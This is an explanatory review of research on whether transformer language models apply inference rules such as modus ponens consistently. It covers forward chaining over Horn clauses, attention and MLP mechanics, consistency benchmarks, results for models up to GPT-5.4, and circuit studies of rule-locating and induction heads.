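# Consistency of rule application in transformer language models

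## Rules, transformers and what consistency requires

An inference rule allows a conclusion to be drawn from premises of a given form, whatever the premises are about. The best-known one is modus ponens, which infers Q from "if P then Q" and P. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It applies an inference rule consistently when it handles every input with the same logical form in the same, correct way. Whether transformers can do this is an open question, and it matters in practice because virtually all modern language models are transformers. Training may teach them rules that hold across all cases, or a collection of narrower regularities that each hold for some cases.

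Two prompts, invented here for illustration, both have the form of modus ponens, the rule that "if P, then Q" and P together imply Q. The first is "If the switch is on, then the lamp glows. The switch is on. Does the lamp glow?" The second is "If Moby is a whale, then Moby is a fish. Moby is a whale. Going only by these statements, is Moby a fish?" Suppose a model answers yes to the first and no to the second. The second answer is correct about real whales but logically wrong, because the rule applies whether or not Q is plausible.

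Average accuracy doesn't show how consistently a model applies rules. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), an early argument that transformers can learn to reason with if-then rules in English, reports scores above 90% on five of six variants of two problem sets from outside the project. Models that average 90% can differ widely in consistency. If its errors fell at random, such a model would get all ten versions of a problem right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If they all fell on problems with implausible conclusions, it would do very badly on those and get everything else right.

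### Horn clauses and forward chaining

Most experiments on this question use a very simple kind of rule called a definite clause, which has any number of conditions and exactly one conclusion. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, write it as A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B, where ∧ means "and" and each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false. A fact is a definite clause with no conditions. Definite clauses are a type of Horn clause, which *Runtime Verification Through Forward Chaining* (2014) defines as having at most one conclusion, so a Horn clause can also have none.

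Horn clauses are popular because a short mechanical procedure, forward chaining, determines what follows from them. *Horn Binary Serialization Analysis* (2016) describes forward chaining as repeatedly applying modus ponens to the known facts and rules until nothing new can be derived. The example below applies it to three facts and three rules.

- Facts: the switch is on; the battery is full; the door is open.
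- Rule 1: if the switch is on and the battery is full, the motor runs.
- Rule 2: if the motor runs and the door is open, the alarm sounds.
- Rule 3: if the alarm sounds, the guard wakes.

In round one, only rule 1 has all its conditions among the facts, so the procedure adds "the motor runs" to the list. All the conditions of rule 2 are now met, so round two adds "the alarm sounds". Round three adds "the guard wakes". Round four adds nothing, so the procedure stops. Vompa and Tammet call the round in which a statement first appears its proof depth, so "the guard wakes" has depth 3.

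Without the fact about the battery, rule 1 doesn't apply, and neither do the rules after it. The conclusions about the motor, the alarm and the guard no longer follow, even though all three rules and the other two facts are still there. Reordering the sentences doesn't change what follows. A model that applies these rules consistently must therefore change its conclusions when a necessary condition is missing, but not when the sentences are reordered.

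### How a transformer processes a prompt

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts one layer's work at position i in a single line:

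hᵢ(new) = hᵢ(old) + aᵢ + fᵢ

Here aᵢ comes from attention and fᵢ from the feed-forward part, usually called the MLP.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the head's output is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

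where d_k is the width of the keys. The product QKᵀ scores every position against every other: a high score means that the query at one position matches the key at another. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head then copies in a weighted average of the values. If three positions score 4, 1 and 1 after scaling, their weights come to about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. So the head mostly copies from the position it should, with a little of the other two mixed in. Queries and keys settle where a head copies from (the key-query channel), and values settle what it copies.

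A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each adds its result to the residual stream. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with keys 64 numbers wide. After attention, the MLP transforms each position separately and is a natural place to compute the "and" in a Horn clause. If a is 1 when the switch is on, b is 1 when the battery is full, and each is 0 otherwise, then max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An MLP consists of many such small operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, stacks 96 layers of attention and MLP.

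Language models add one restriction, causal masking, which lets a position copy only from itself and earlier positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as standard for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its recent models. If the prompt lists its rules before its facts, the positions that hold rule 1 have no information about whether the switch is on, so a later position has to combine the rule with the facts. The order of rules and facts therefore changes what a masked transformer has to compute, although it makes no difference to forward chaining. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on Horn-clause problems and tested them on problems of a kind absent from training but no larger or deeper than the training problems. When they removed the mask within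 the problem statement, accuracy on direct answers rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points (±7.1).

A model that answers immediately must also fit every round of forward chaining into its fixed number of layers. With chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps before the answer. A step such as "The motor runs" is then part of the text, and later positions can copy from it as they would from any fact in the prompt.

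### Three things a model might have learned

Pirozelli and Cozman (2025), in *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, give an example of why a correct answer is little evidence of how a model reached it. A model is given the statements that all mammals are vertebrates and that all dogs are mammals, and correctly answers that dogs are vertebrates. It may have combined the two statements, recalled "dogs are vertebrates" from training, or relied on dogs' resemblance to something familiar, such as cats.

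For inference rules in general, a transformer might use one general procedure, a store of remembered cases, or a patchwork. A general procedure has to be abstract, which *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) takes to mean that it refers to no particular inputs. The paper's toy example compares "map any input to itself" with "map a to a and b to b". The two behave identically on an alphabet of just a and b, but only the first gives an output for c. Remembered cases are like the second, a list of inputs with their answers.

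A patchwork of partial rules lies in between. Each agrees with the full rule in only some cases, but together they cover many of the cases. Suppose a model has learned two such partial rules. Under the first, it repeats the conclusion of a rule stated in the problem whenever a fact comes right after that rule. Under the second, it affirms whatever sounds true of the world. These two partial rules work very well on everyday problems in a standard layout.

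| Input | General procedure | Remembered cases | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp prompt, word for word from training | right | right | right |
| Same layout, new but sensible content | right | guess | right |
| Implausible conclusion, fact straight after the rule | right | guess | its partial rules conflict |
| Implausible conclusion, fact far from the rule | right | guess | wrong |
| Rule with two conditions, one of them missing | right | guess | wrong |

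All attention heads add to the same residual stream, so partial rules that disagree are summed, and the stronger signal determines the output. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the right rule.

A right answer is weak evidence that a model has internalised a rule, as Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues argue. Even if the rule describes the task and the model succeeds at it, that conclusion requires a further premise, that the model would fail without the rule. Experimenters rarely have grounds for this premise. For instance, words with similar vectors will tend to get similar treatment whether or not the model applies an abstract rule.

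Pirozelli and Cozman describe a possible example of a patchwork. They trained transformers from scratch on strings of letters in which "cf" means "c implies f", so the models could not benefit from training on other text. Nearly all models with two or more layers scored above 99% on two-step problems. Memorizing the training problems cannot explain this accuracy, because there were 900,000 of them and the alphabet allows about 1.13 trillion different chains of the required length. But on problems with a letter absent from training, the best models reached only 93%, and on three-step problems they fitted the training set almost perfectly but failed on new examples. The proposed explanation is that attention heads detect single links (p implies q, q implies r) while the MLP checks whether it has learned that combination as valid. This is a hypothesis, based on attention maps from two models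 that leave some of the models' correct answers unexplained.

The dispute is older than transformers. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, so anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that this requires symbolic rules that simple neural networks lack. Around the same time, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned English past tenses with no explicit rule for adding "-ed". Pinker and Prince replied that it had picked up associations and broke down on unfamiliar verbs. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) recalls the general charge that such networks were merely statistical approximations of linguistic behaviour, and thinks the success of language models warrants a careful re-examination.

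### Why a rule might stay partial: capacity or training

Suppose a model does hold a patchwork. One explanation is that it has no room for anything better, and "room" can mean two things.

Capacity can mean the number of distinct relations that a layer's weights can store and recover reliably. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies this for the key-query channel. The limited resource is the total key dimension, D_K = h × d_k, the number of heads times the key width of each, which is 512 in the original transformer. When a model has more items to represent than its vectors have dimensions, it stores them in overlapping directions (superposition), and the overlaps cause errors (interference). According to Adler, past a certain number of relations, no training procedure or dataset can make the layer recover them all. If the same limit applies to inference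 rules, the matching of facts to conditions would share limited space with everything else the layer stores, and so would work for some statements and not for others.

That last step is a conjecture, since Adler's analysis concerns relations between tokens in a single layer. There is also reason to doubt it, because a general rule can take up much less space than the cases it replaces. By Pirozelli and Cozman's count, even an economical version of the patchwork they propose needs 422,500 combinations for two-step problems and about 274 million for three-step ones, whereas the step-by-step algorithm in the same paper handles the extra step by running its loop once more. Limited space could just as well push a model towards the general rule.

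Room can also mean bandwidth, the amount of information attention can carry accurately from earlier positions to later ones. The weights may hold the whole rule, but the model can still fail when a prompt has forty relevant facts and the answer depends on combining them at one position. (Elhage and colleagues use "bandwidth" for something related, the space in the residual stream through which layers pass results to one another.) Theories of this kind have a mixed record. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared several theories of which tasks are hard for transformers, including a bandwidth model called BAPO, and found that none accounts for the observed successes and failures. For example, BAPO predicts that transformers should struggle to tell whether a string of ones and zeros contains more ones, but the paper reports transformers that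 succeed at it.

The rival explanation is that the network can represent the full rule but training never finds it. A full rule may need only a small network. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) constructs by hand a single transformer block, with two attention heads and an MLP eight units wide, that computes exactly any rule in which a cell's next value depends on the cell and its two neighbours. The paper presents this as a result about the architecture and does not claim that training would find those weights. Training may well find something else, because data often contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer without being what makes it correct. In one of Vompa and Tammet's sets of randomly generated problems, the number of times the queried statement appeared had a correlation of 0.43 with whether it was provable, so a model can lower its error considerably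 by counting mentions, without doing any deduction.

These explanations predict different errors. If storage is the limit, failures should depend on which relations the model has to tell apart, even in brief prompts, and increasing the key dimension should help. If bandwidth is the limit, failures should grow with the amount of information the model has to combine from a prompt, and writing out intermediate steps should reduce them. If training is at fault, a network of the same size should do better when trained on better data. More than one explanation may be correct. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that Keyon Vafa of Harvard and coworkers trained on New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable routes, but the street map they recovered from its internal state had flyovers that do not exist, and closures and diversions in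 the prompt led it to propose impossible routes. According to the article, capacity and the focus of training both seem to affect how well models build such representations.

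## How consistency is measured and how models score

To test consistency, researchers write one logical problem in several versions and compare a model's answers. Some changes, such as new names, a new order or a new subject, shouldn't affect the answer. Others, such as a negated question or an extra step, have an effect the researchers can work out beforehand. The versions below, invented for illustration, all start from the lamp problem.

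| Change | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | If the switch is on, the lamp glows. The switch is on. Does the lamp glow? | yes |
| New names | If the dax is on, the wug glows. The dax is on. Does the wug glow? | yes |
| New order | The switch is on. If the switch is on, the lamp glows. Does the lamp glow? | yes |
| New subject | If the river rises, the bridge closes. The river rises. Does the bridge close? | yes |
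| Negation | If the switch is on, the lamp glows. The switch is on. Is it false that the lamp glows? | no |
| One more step | If the switch is on, the lamp glows. If the lamp glows, moths come. The switch is on. Do moths come? | yes |

The strictest score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right.

Rewording a problem can easily change its logic by accident. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly infers "I own a car" from "My car has four wheels". If "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, so a model is right to change its answer. The paper's method avoids this by rewriting the problem in formal logic, using transformations that provably preserve its meaning, and then translating it back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird".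 Given that Tweety is a bird, either premise implies that Tweety can fly.

Zhou and colleagues designed 20 ways to rewrite problems and tested six language models on 3,091 pairs of original and rewritten problems. The models contradicted themselves often enough to reveal many defects that ordinary scoring missed, especially when the rewriting changed the symbols or the conclusion. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning only partly helped. This kind of test needs no answer key, because it compares a model's answers with each other. But a model can pass by being wrong both times, so agreement alone doesn't establish consistent rule application.

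### Random slips and missing cases

A model might get 90% of its answers right on a test with eight versions of every problem. If its errors are random, it would get all eight versions right on about 43% of the problems (0.9 to the eighth power). If the errors all fall on the same tenth of the problems, the figure is 90%. Random errors suggest that the model has the rule but applies it unreliably, whereas errors concentrated on the same problems suggest that its rule, or patchwork of partial rules, doesn't cover those cases.

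Missing cases can also produce a very low score. Suppose one of the eight versions is a negated question, and the model gets every negated question wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is 87.5%, but it doesn't get a single problem fully right. A low score on the strict measure could therefore mean either noise or a gap, and only a breakdown by version can tell them apart. (A more direct method is to remove chosen cases from training and see what the model does with them, but that requires training a model for the purpose.)

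An average over inference rules can likewise hide a low score on one rule. A model that scores 100% on six rules and 30% on a seventh averages 90%. Two benchmarks from 2024, LogicBench and LogicAsker, therefore score each inference rule separately.

He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, provide data on whether errors cluster. They built puzzles by nesting seven inference rules, including modus ponens, into trees of up to eight levels, then filled each tree with five different sets of sentences. The sentences within a puzzle are unrelated (one puzzle combines coral reefs with frying in olive oil), so world knowledge is little help. Their Consistency Ratio is the share of trees for which a model gets all five versions right. The table gives accuracy, then the Consistency Ratio, both in percent.

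| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 7 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 96 / 90 | 83 / 65 | 71 / 50 | 25 / 5 | 7 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 / 70 | 76 / 55 | 47 / 15 | 19 / 5 | 7 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 / 65 | 67 / 35 | 10 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 66 / 45 | 56 / 30 | 7 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

We can learn little about consistency from the near-zero ratios the paper emphasises at depths 7 and 8, because accuracy there is 25% at best. A model with 25% accuracy and independent errors would get all five versions right in about one tree in a thousand. The shallower puzzles are more informative. At depth 4, independent errors would give Qwen3-235B a ratio of about 18% (0.71 to the fifth power), but its actual ratio is 50%. At depth 2, they would give DeepSeek-R1 about 25%, but its actual ratio is 55%. The errors therefore cluster by tree, with models repeatedly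 failing on some logical structures whatever the sentences are about.

Missing cases would produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin. The ratios move in steps of five points, which suggests only about twenty trees per depth, and some trees may be harder than others of the same depth. Models could also answer "Unknown", which never counted as correct. He and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of another model, o4-mini, partly to how often it gave that answer. All of these models have since been superseded, so the scores don't show what current systems can do.

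In the same paper, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, started with an average accuracy of 13% and a Consistency Ratio of 1%. After 400 steps of further training on puzzles of this kind, it reached 60% and 41%, higher than any of the larger models. Its size hadn't changed, so limited capacity can't explain most of its earlier failures. However, the test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the model could have improved by learning more narrow rules rather than a general one.

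### Good scores beside incoherent rules

A model may score well when its final answers are compared, yet not keep track of the situation those answers are about. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

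They propose better tests for any domain that works like a finite automaton, meaning a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A state might be a position on a board or a place on a street map. The tests compare pairs of histories:

- **Compression:** if two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two histories lead to different states, the model should find the continuations that are valid after one and not after the other.

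Both have counterparts in forward chaining: reordering the facts is a case for compression, and removing a necessary fact is a case for distinction.

Vafa and colleagues score distinction using the shortest continuations that separate the two states. Recall is the share of these that the model also treats as separating the states. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that actually separate them. When both histories lead to the same state, no continuation separates them, so any difference in how the model treats them is an error.

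The New York taxi model mentioned earlier is one of several trained for this paper. One was trained on shortest routes. Nearly all of its next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes it generated between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. But it scored only 0.10 on compression and 0.20 on distinction recall, where a perfect map would score 1. When the researchers replaced a random tenth of its turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%.

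Another transformer learned from random walks through the city. It scored 1.00 on distinction recall and 0.50 on compression, so it could tell different situations apart but often failed to recognise identical ones. It handled detours much better. Its routes remained valid when the experimenters replaced a tenth of the turns, and 97% were valid when they replaced half.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether noise could explain the random-walk model's errors. They randomly corrupted correct directions at the model's error rate and reconstructed a street map from the result. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the model, so random mistakes added to a correct map could not alone explain the model's errors.

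The same paper tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53. These models are also old, but the results still show that a test of accuracy can miss inconsistency in how a model treats equivalent clues.

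Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, look for incoherence in a model's probabilities, before it gives any answer. In September 2026 they reported tests on pre-trained models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They take the probability of a word such as "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a", and rescale it to estimate whether the model treats "dog" as an acceptable continuation. They do the same for "mammal". If the two estimates are p and q, the probability that "if dog, then mammal" holds is

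1 − p(1 − q)

because an implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part false. With p and q both at 0.5, as for a model with no information, the result is 0.75. A model passes an item if it scores above that baseline.

Larger models often did worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the pass rate on implications of this kind fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest. On transitivity, which combines "a Golden Retriever is a dog" with "every dog is a mammal", it fell from 81.0% to 40.4%. Larger models in the Llama and Qwen families also did worse overall.

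This doesn't show that larger models reason worse, and Richardson and colleagues warn against that reading. A model can pass the measure just by giving both statements a low probability. If p and q are both 0.1, the implication scores 0.91 and passes, but if p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, it scores 0.68 and fails, even though the model rates both statements as likely. In the Gemma family, larger models gave relatively more probability to the specific word than to the general one. That may partly reflect better prediction of ordinary text, since people rarely call a Golden Retriever a mammal.

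Scores on negation were low at every model size, between 15.9% and 23.1%. To pass, a model has to accept a word after "is" and reject it after "is not", or the reverse. In roughly four cases out of five, the models accepted the word in both places or rejected it in both. All of these tests measure how consistent a model's stored associations are with each other. They don't ask the model to apply a rule given in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about modus ponens.

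### Following a new rule and stating a known one

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used made-up languages to test whether models can apply rules they have never seen. A model that could only repeat familiar patterns should fail this test. The researchers gave GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 a description of each language in English, with no sample output. They tested Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode both on and off.

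In one test, the prompt listed rare pairs of letters and asked for a story in a language made from them. A control prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. The rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story in the new language, and 0.2% in the control. This shows that GPT-4o responded to the instruction about how to use the pairs, not just to their presence in the prompt.

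Translation between made-up languages was harder. One task combined about 15 constraints, such as the ending "-qw" marking the past tense in one language and the future in the other. All the models' outputs were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. A second task had about 17 constraints, and its answers were mostly numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking on, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama-3.

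These successes are good evidence that some models can act on an unfamiliar rule, but not that they do so consistently. Zimmerman and colleagues set aside consistency across contexts to argue that such rule-following exists at all. The sharp drop on the second task is what we would expect if the models had partial rules tied to familiar symbols. But that task also had more constraints, so the change of symbols may not fully explain the drop.

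The opposite failure is to know a rule and not apply it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, used the same two numbers as its example, and got the right answer. GPT-4o also explained the method correctly but got the comparison wrong. A model's ability to state modus ponens is therefore weak evidence that it applies modus ponens reliably.

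Zhang goes much further and blames the architecture, arguing that training on next-word prediction produces separate, unconnected pathways for describing a procedure and carrying it out. Zhang also argues that MLPs can't multiply two numbers exactly, because their outputs are piecewise linear (built from straight segments), so they memorise results instead.

The point about multiplication doesn't apply to Horn clauses, whether or not it holds for arithmetic, because the "and" in a rule only has to multiply zeros and ones, and the small MLP operation described earlier does that exactly. Zhang also limits the analysis to models that work without tools or written intermediate steps, which matters a great deal for the most recent results.

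### Reasoning models in 2026

Early language models were sensitive to the order of the premises in a prompt. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* credits Chen and colleagues with showing this in 2024 for both deductive and mathematical problems. The effect now looks much weaker, at least on simple tasks.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of 4 to 1,024 people in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked models about the two people at the ends. Shuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewriting them in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning.

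The task has a shortcut, because a person at the end of the line appears in only one sentence, and that sentence is enough to tell which end it is. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the chain. The failures are more striking because the shortcut would have been enough to answer correctly.

Jiang and Zhai count how often a model gets both the original and the rewritten version right. The first row below gives GPT-4.1's results for lines of 1,024 people, where its average accuracy was 73.1%. The other rows show what three simple explanations would predict at the same accuracy.

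| | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 32.7% | 10.5% |
| Independent slips | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% |
| Knows 46% of the problems, tosses a coin on the rest | 59.7% | 26.9% | 13.4% |
| Always wrong on the same problems | 73.1% | 0% | 26.9% |

GPT-4.1's consistency falls between the levels expected from independent slips and from coin tosses. With only two versions of each problem and yes-or-no answers, a model that guesses whenever a case is missing is hard to distinguish from one that slips at random. More versions per problem would help, as would questions that are harder to guess correctly.

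In the same tests, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when the wording changed from "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right". It answered yes to 78% of these left-right questions, although yes was correct only half the time, a bias that random errors wouldn't produce. Made-up words for directions were harder still. The prompt explained how the two words related to each other, but the models mostly failed to use this rule, and accuracy on the rewritten versions was only 54.6%.

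These scores come from models that wrote little or no reasoning before answering. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table shows its accuracy on each version and how often it gave the same answer to both.

| Reasoning effort | Line length | Original right | Rewritten right | Same answer |
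|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1,024 | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 4 to 1,024 | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 4 to 1,024 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 4 to 1,024 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| None | 2,048 | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 2,048 | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 2,048 | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 2,048 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

On this task, the older failures have almost disappeared for lines of up to 1,024 people when GPT-5.4 reasons at medium or high effort. They remain when it answers immediately, and they return at 2,048 people even at high effort, where rewriting the sentences lowered the score by 29 points. Length may not be the only cause, because the longest problems also presented the information differently. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may well do better.

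The low-effort result at 2,048 people again shows that agreement alone isn't enough to establish that a model applies a rule correctly. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions of a question 82.5% of the time, more often than at any other effort level, but its accuracy on the rewritten versions was barely better than chance. A model that always answered yes would give matching answers every time and be right on half the questions.

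Reasoning models still struggled with harder logic problems in early 2026. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested them on 2-SAT problems, which ask whether a set of statements of the form "A or B", where either part may be negated, can all be true together. Each statement is equivalent to a rule, since "A or B" means the same as "if not A, then B". Reordering the statements, renaming the variables and adding irrelevant material sharply changed performance, even when the problems stayed the same size. The models were also better at deciding whether a solution existed than at producing one.

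## Circuits that carry out a rule step by step

Comparing a model's answers can show that it treats two versions of a problem differently, but not why. To explain the difference, researchers look inside the model for a circuit, which is a set of connected attention heads and neurons that carries out a particular computation. A model that used the same circuit for modus ponens across subjects and layouts would be applying something close to a general rule, rather than a collection of separate procedures for different layouts.

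Applying a rule takes roughly five operations. Suppose a prompt contains the rule "if the motor runs and the door is open, the alarm sounds", other rules, some facts, and the question "does the alarm sound?"

1. Find the rule. An attention head can do this if its query at "alarm" in the question matches its key at "alarm" in the rule.
2. Find the facts about the motor and the door. This is also a matching job, so attention heads can do it.
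3. Bind each fact to the right term, so that "open" goes with the door and not the motor. A head can do this by copying a label for the term to the position that holds the fact.
4. Derive the conclusion. An MLP can compute the "and", and if a rule has only one condition, copying may be enough.
5. Pass the conclusion on to the next rule. Later layers can read it from the residual stream, or the model can write it out as text.

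### Finding the rule and the facts

In *A Implies B* (2024), researchers at Purdue University and Google traced how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B solve short logic problems. A typical problem gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. Given a few solved examples, the model writes a short proof: "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

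The analysis focuses on the first word of the proof, here "A". To get it right, the model must already have found the right rule and fact. Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for about 83% of the "or" problems and Mistral-7B for about 70%. Both did worse with "and", so the researchers studied these two models on "or" problems only. "A or B implies C" is equivalent to two Horn clauses with one condition each, "A implies C" and "B implies C", so neither model had to check that two conditions were both true.

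The researchers paired each problem with a copy that asked about E instead of C, which changes the correct first word from A to D. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another to measure its effect. If copying a head's output from the E run into the C run pushed the model towards D, that head helped the model use the question to choose its answer. Only a few heads had a strong effect, and they fell into four families.

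Rule-locating heads work at the position of the variable in the question. One such head in Gemma-2-9B puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule. Mover heads copy the result to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. From there, fact-processing heads attend to the sentence with the relevant fact, which gets about 60% of one head's attention, and decision heads put most of their attention on the letter the model should write.

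The researchers tested whether these heads were sufficient by freezing all other heads at their activations from the paired problem, so that only these heads responded to the actual question. In the table below, 1 means the model favours the right answer as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it favours the paired problem's answer just as strongly.

| Heads free to respond | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
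|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads were enough to recover 94% of the normal preference, and removing any family of heads destroyed most of the effect. The test shows that the circuit is sufficient to carry the effect of changing the question, but not that these heads do all the reasoning. The paired problem had the same rules and facts, so the frozen heads still supplied whatever earlier layers had computed about them, and the MLPs could still change their outputs in response to the new question.

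Two further experiments support the roles assigned to the heads. In the first, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer, and copied only the keys from the swapped prompt into the original run. This disrupted the rule-locating heads most, as we'd expect if they find a rule by its content, since the copied keys would then direct them to the wrong place. In the second, the researchers swapped the truth values of A and B. In Mistral-7B, the only keys in the facts section with a large effect belonged to a group containing fact-processing heads.

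Some heads worked for only one kind of rule. One of Mistral-7B's mover heads worked only when the question was about the one-condition rule, "D implies E". In Gemma-2-9B, a head outside the main circuit tended to find the right fact for one-condition rules but was inconsistent for "or" rules. Mistral-7B was also more accurate on questions about the one-condition rule (96%) than on the others (70%). The experiments show that a circuit can combine shared parts with parts that serve only some rules, but they don't establish that these heads cause the accuracy gap.

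The researchers tested the circuit only on problems that used single capital letters in the same layout and needed one rule. The models reused the rule-locating and decision heads when they then wrote out the rule, but the researchers left longer chains of rules for future work.

### How two layers can match any symbol

A rule-locating head has to match the C in the question with the C in the rule, and do the same for any other letter. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, explain how a transformer can learn this kind of matching. They study induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B C" appeared earlier and the text now reads "A B", an induction head predicts C.

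This takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C also holds a record of B. When B appears again, a head in the second layer finds the position with that record and copies C from it.

If x is the vector for the current token and y is the vector for the token recorded at an earlier position, the second head's matching score is roughly

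xᵀ W_QK W_OV y

where W_OV determines what the first head writes and W_QK determines how the second head matches. In the trained network, the product of the two matrices was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, plus noise. The score is then about λxᵀy, which is high when x and y are the same token, whichever token that is. Matching of this kind is therefore abstract, as a general rule has to be.

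For this to work, the first head must write to the same subspace that the second head reads from. Song and colleagues trained a small network with two attention layers and no MLPs on sequences of 64 tokens, each containing a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. For about 2,000 training steps, the network learned little more than which tokens were common. Then the two heads' subspaces suddenly aligned, and errors fell sharply, including on tests with longer segments and different token frequencies. A one-layer network never learned to copy.

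The two-layer network didn't always learn the rule, however. When the researchers drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, it failed to generalise within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it could memorise the segments instead. The network was the same size in every run, so in this case the variety of the training data determined whether it learned the rule or memorised the segments.

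Song and colleagues found similar subspaces in pre-trained language models. They estimated the shared subspace from the induction heads and removed it from a quarter of all attention heads, which greatly reduced accuracy on copying. When they instead restricted those heads to the subspace, accuracy fell only slightly, even though the subspace had about a twentieth of the full number of dimensions in most models.

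They also removed the 50 strongest induction heads from several models and asked them to sort objects into categories. With ordinary labels such as "animal" and "plant", the removal made little difference. With arbitrary symbols as labels, accuracy fell much further than when they removed random heads. They suggest that the models rely on memorised facts for familiar prompts and combine those facts with induction heads for unfamiliar ones. If so, a model can use different mechanisms for two prompts with the same form, depending on whether the words are familiar.

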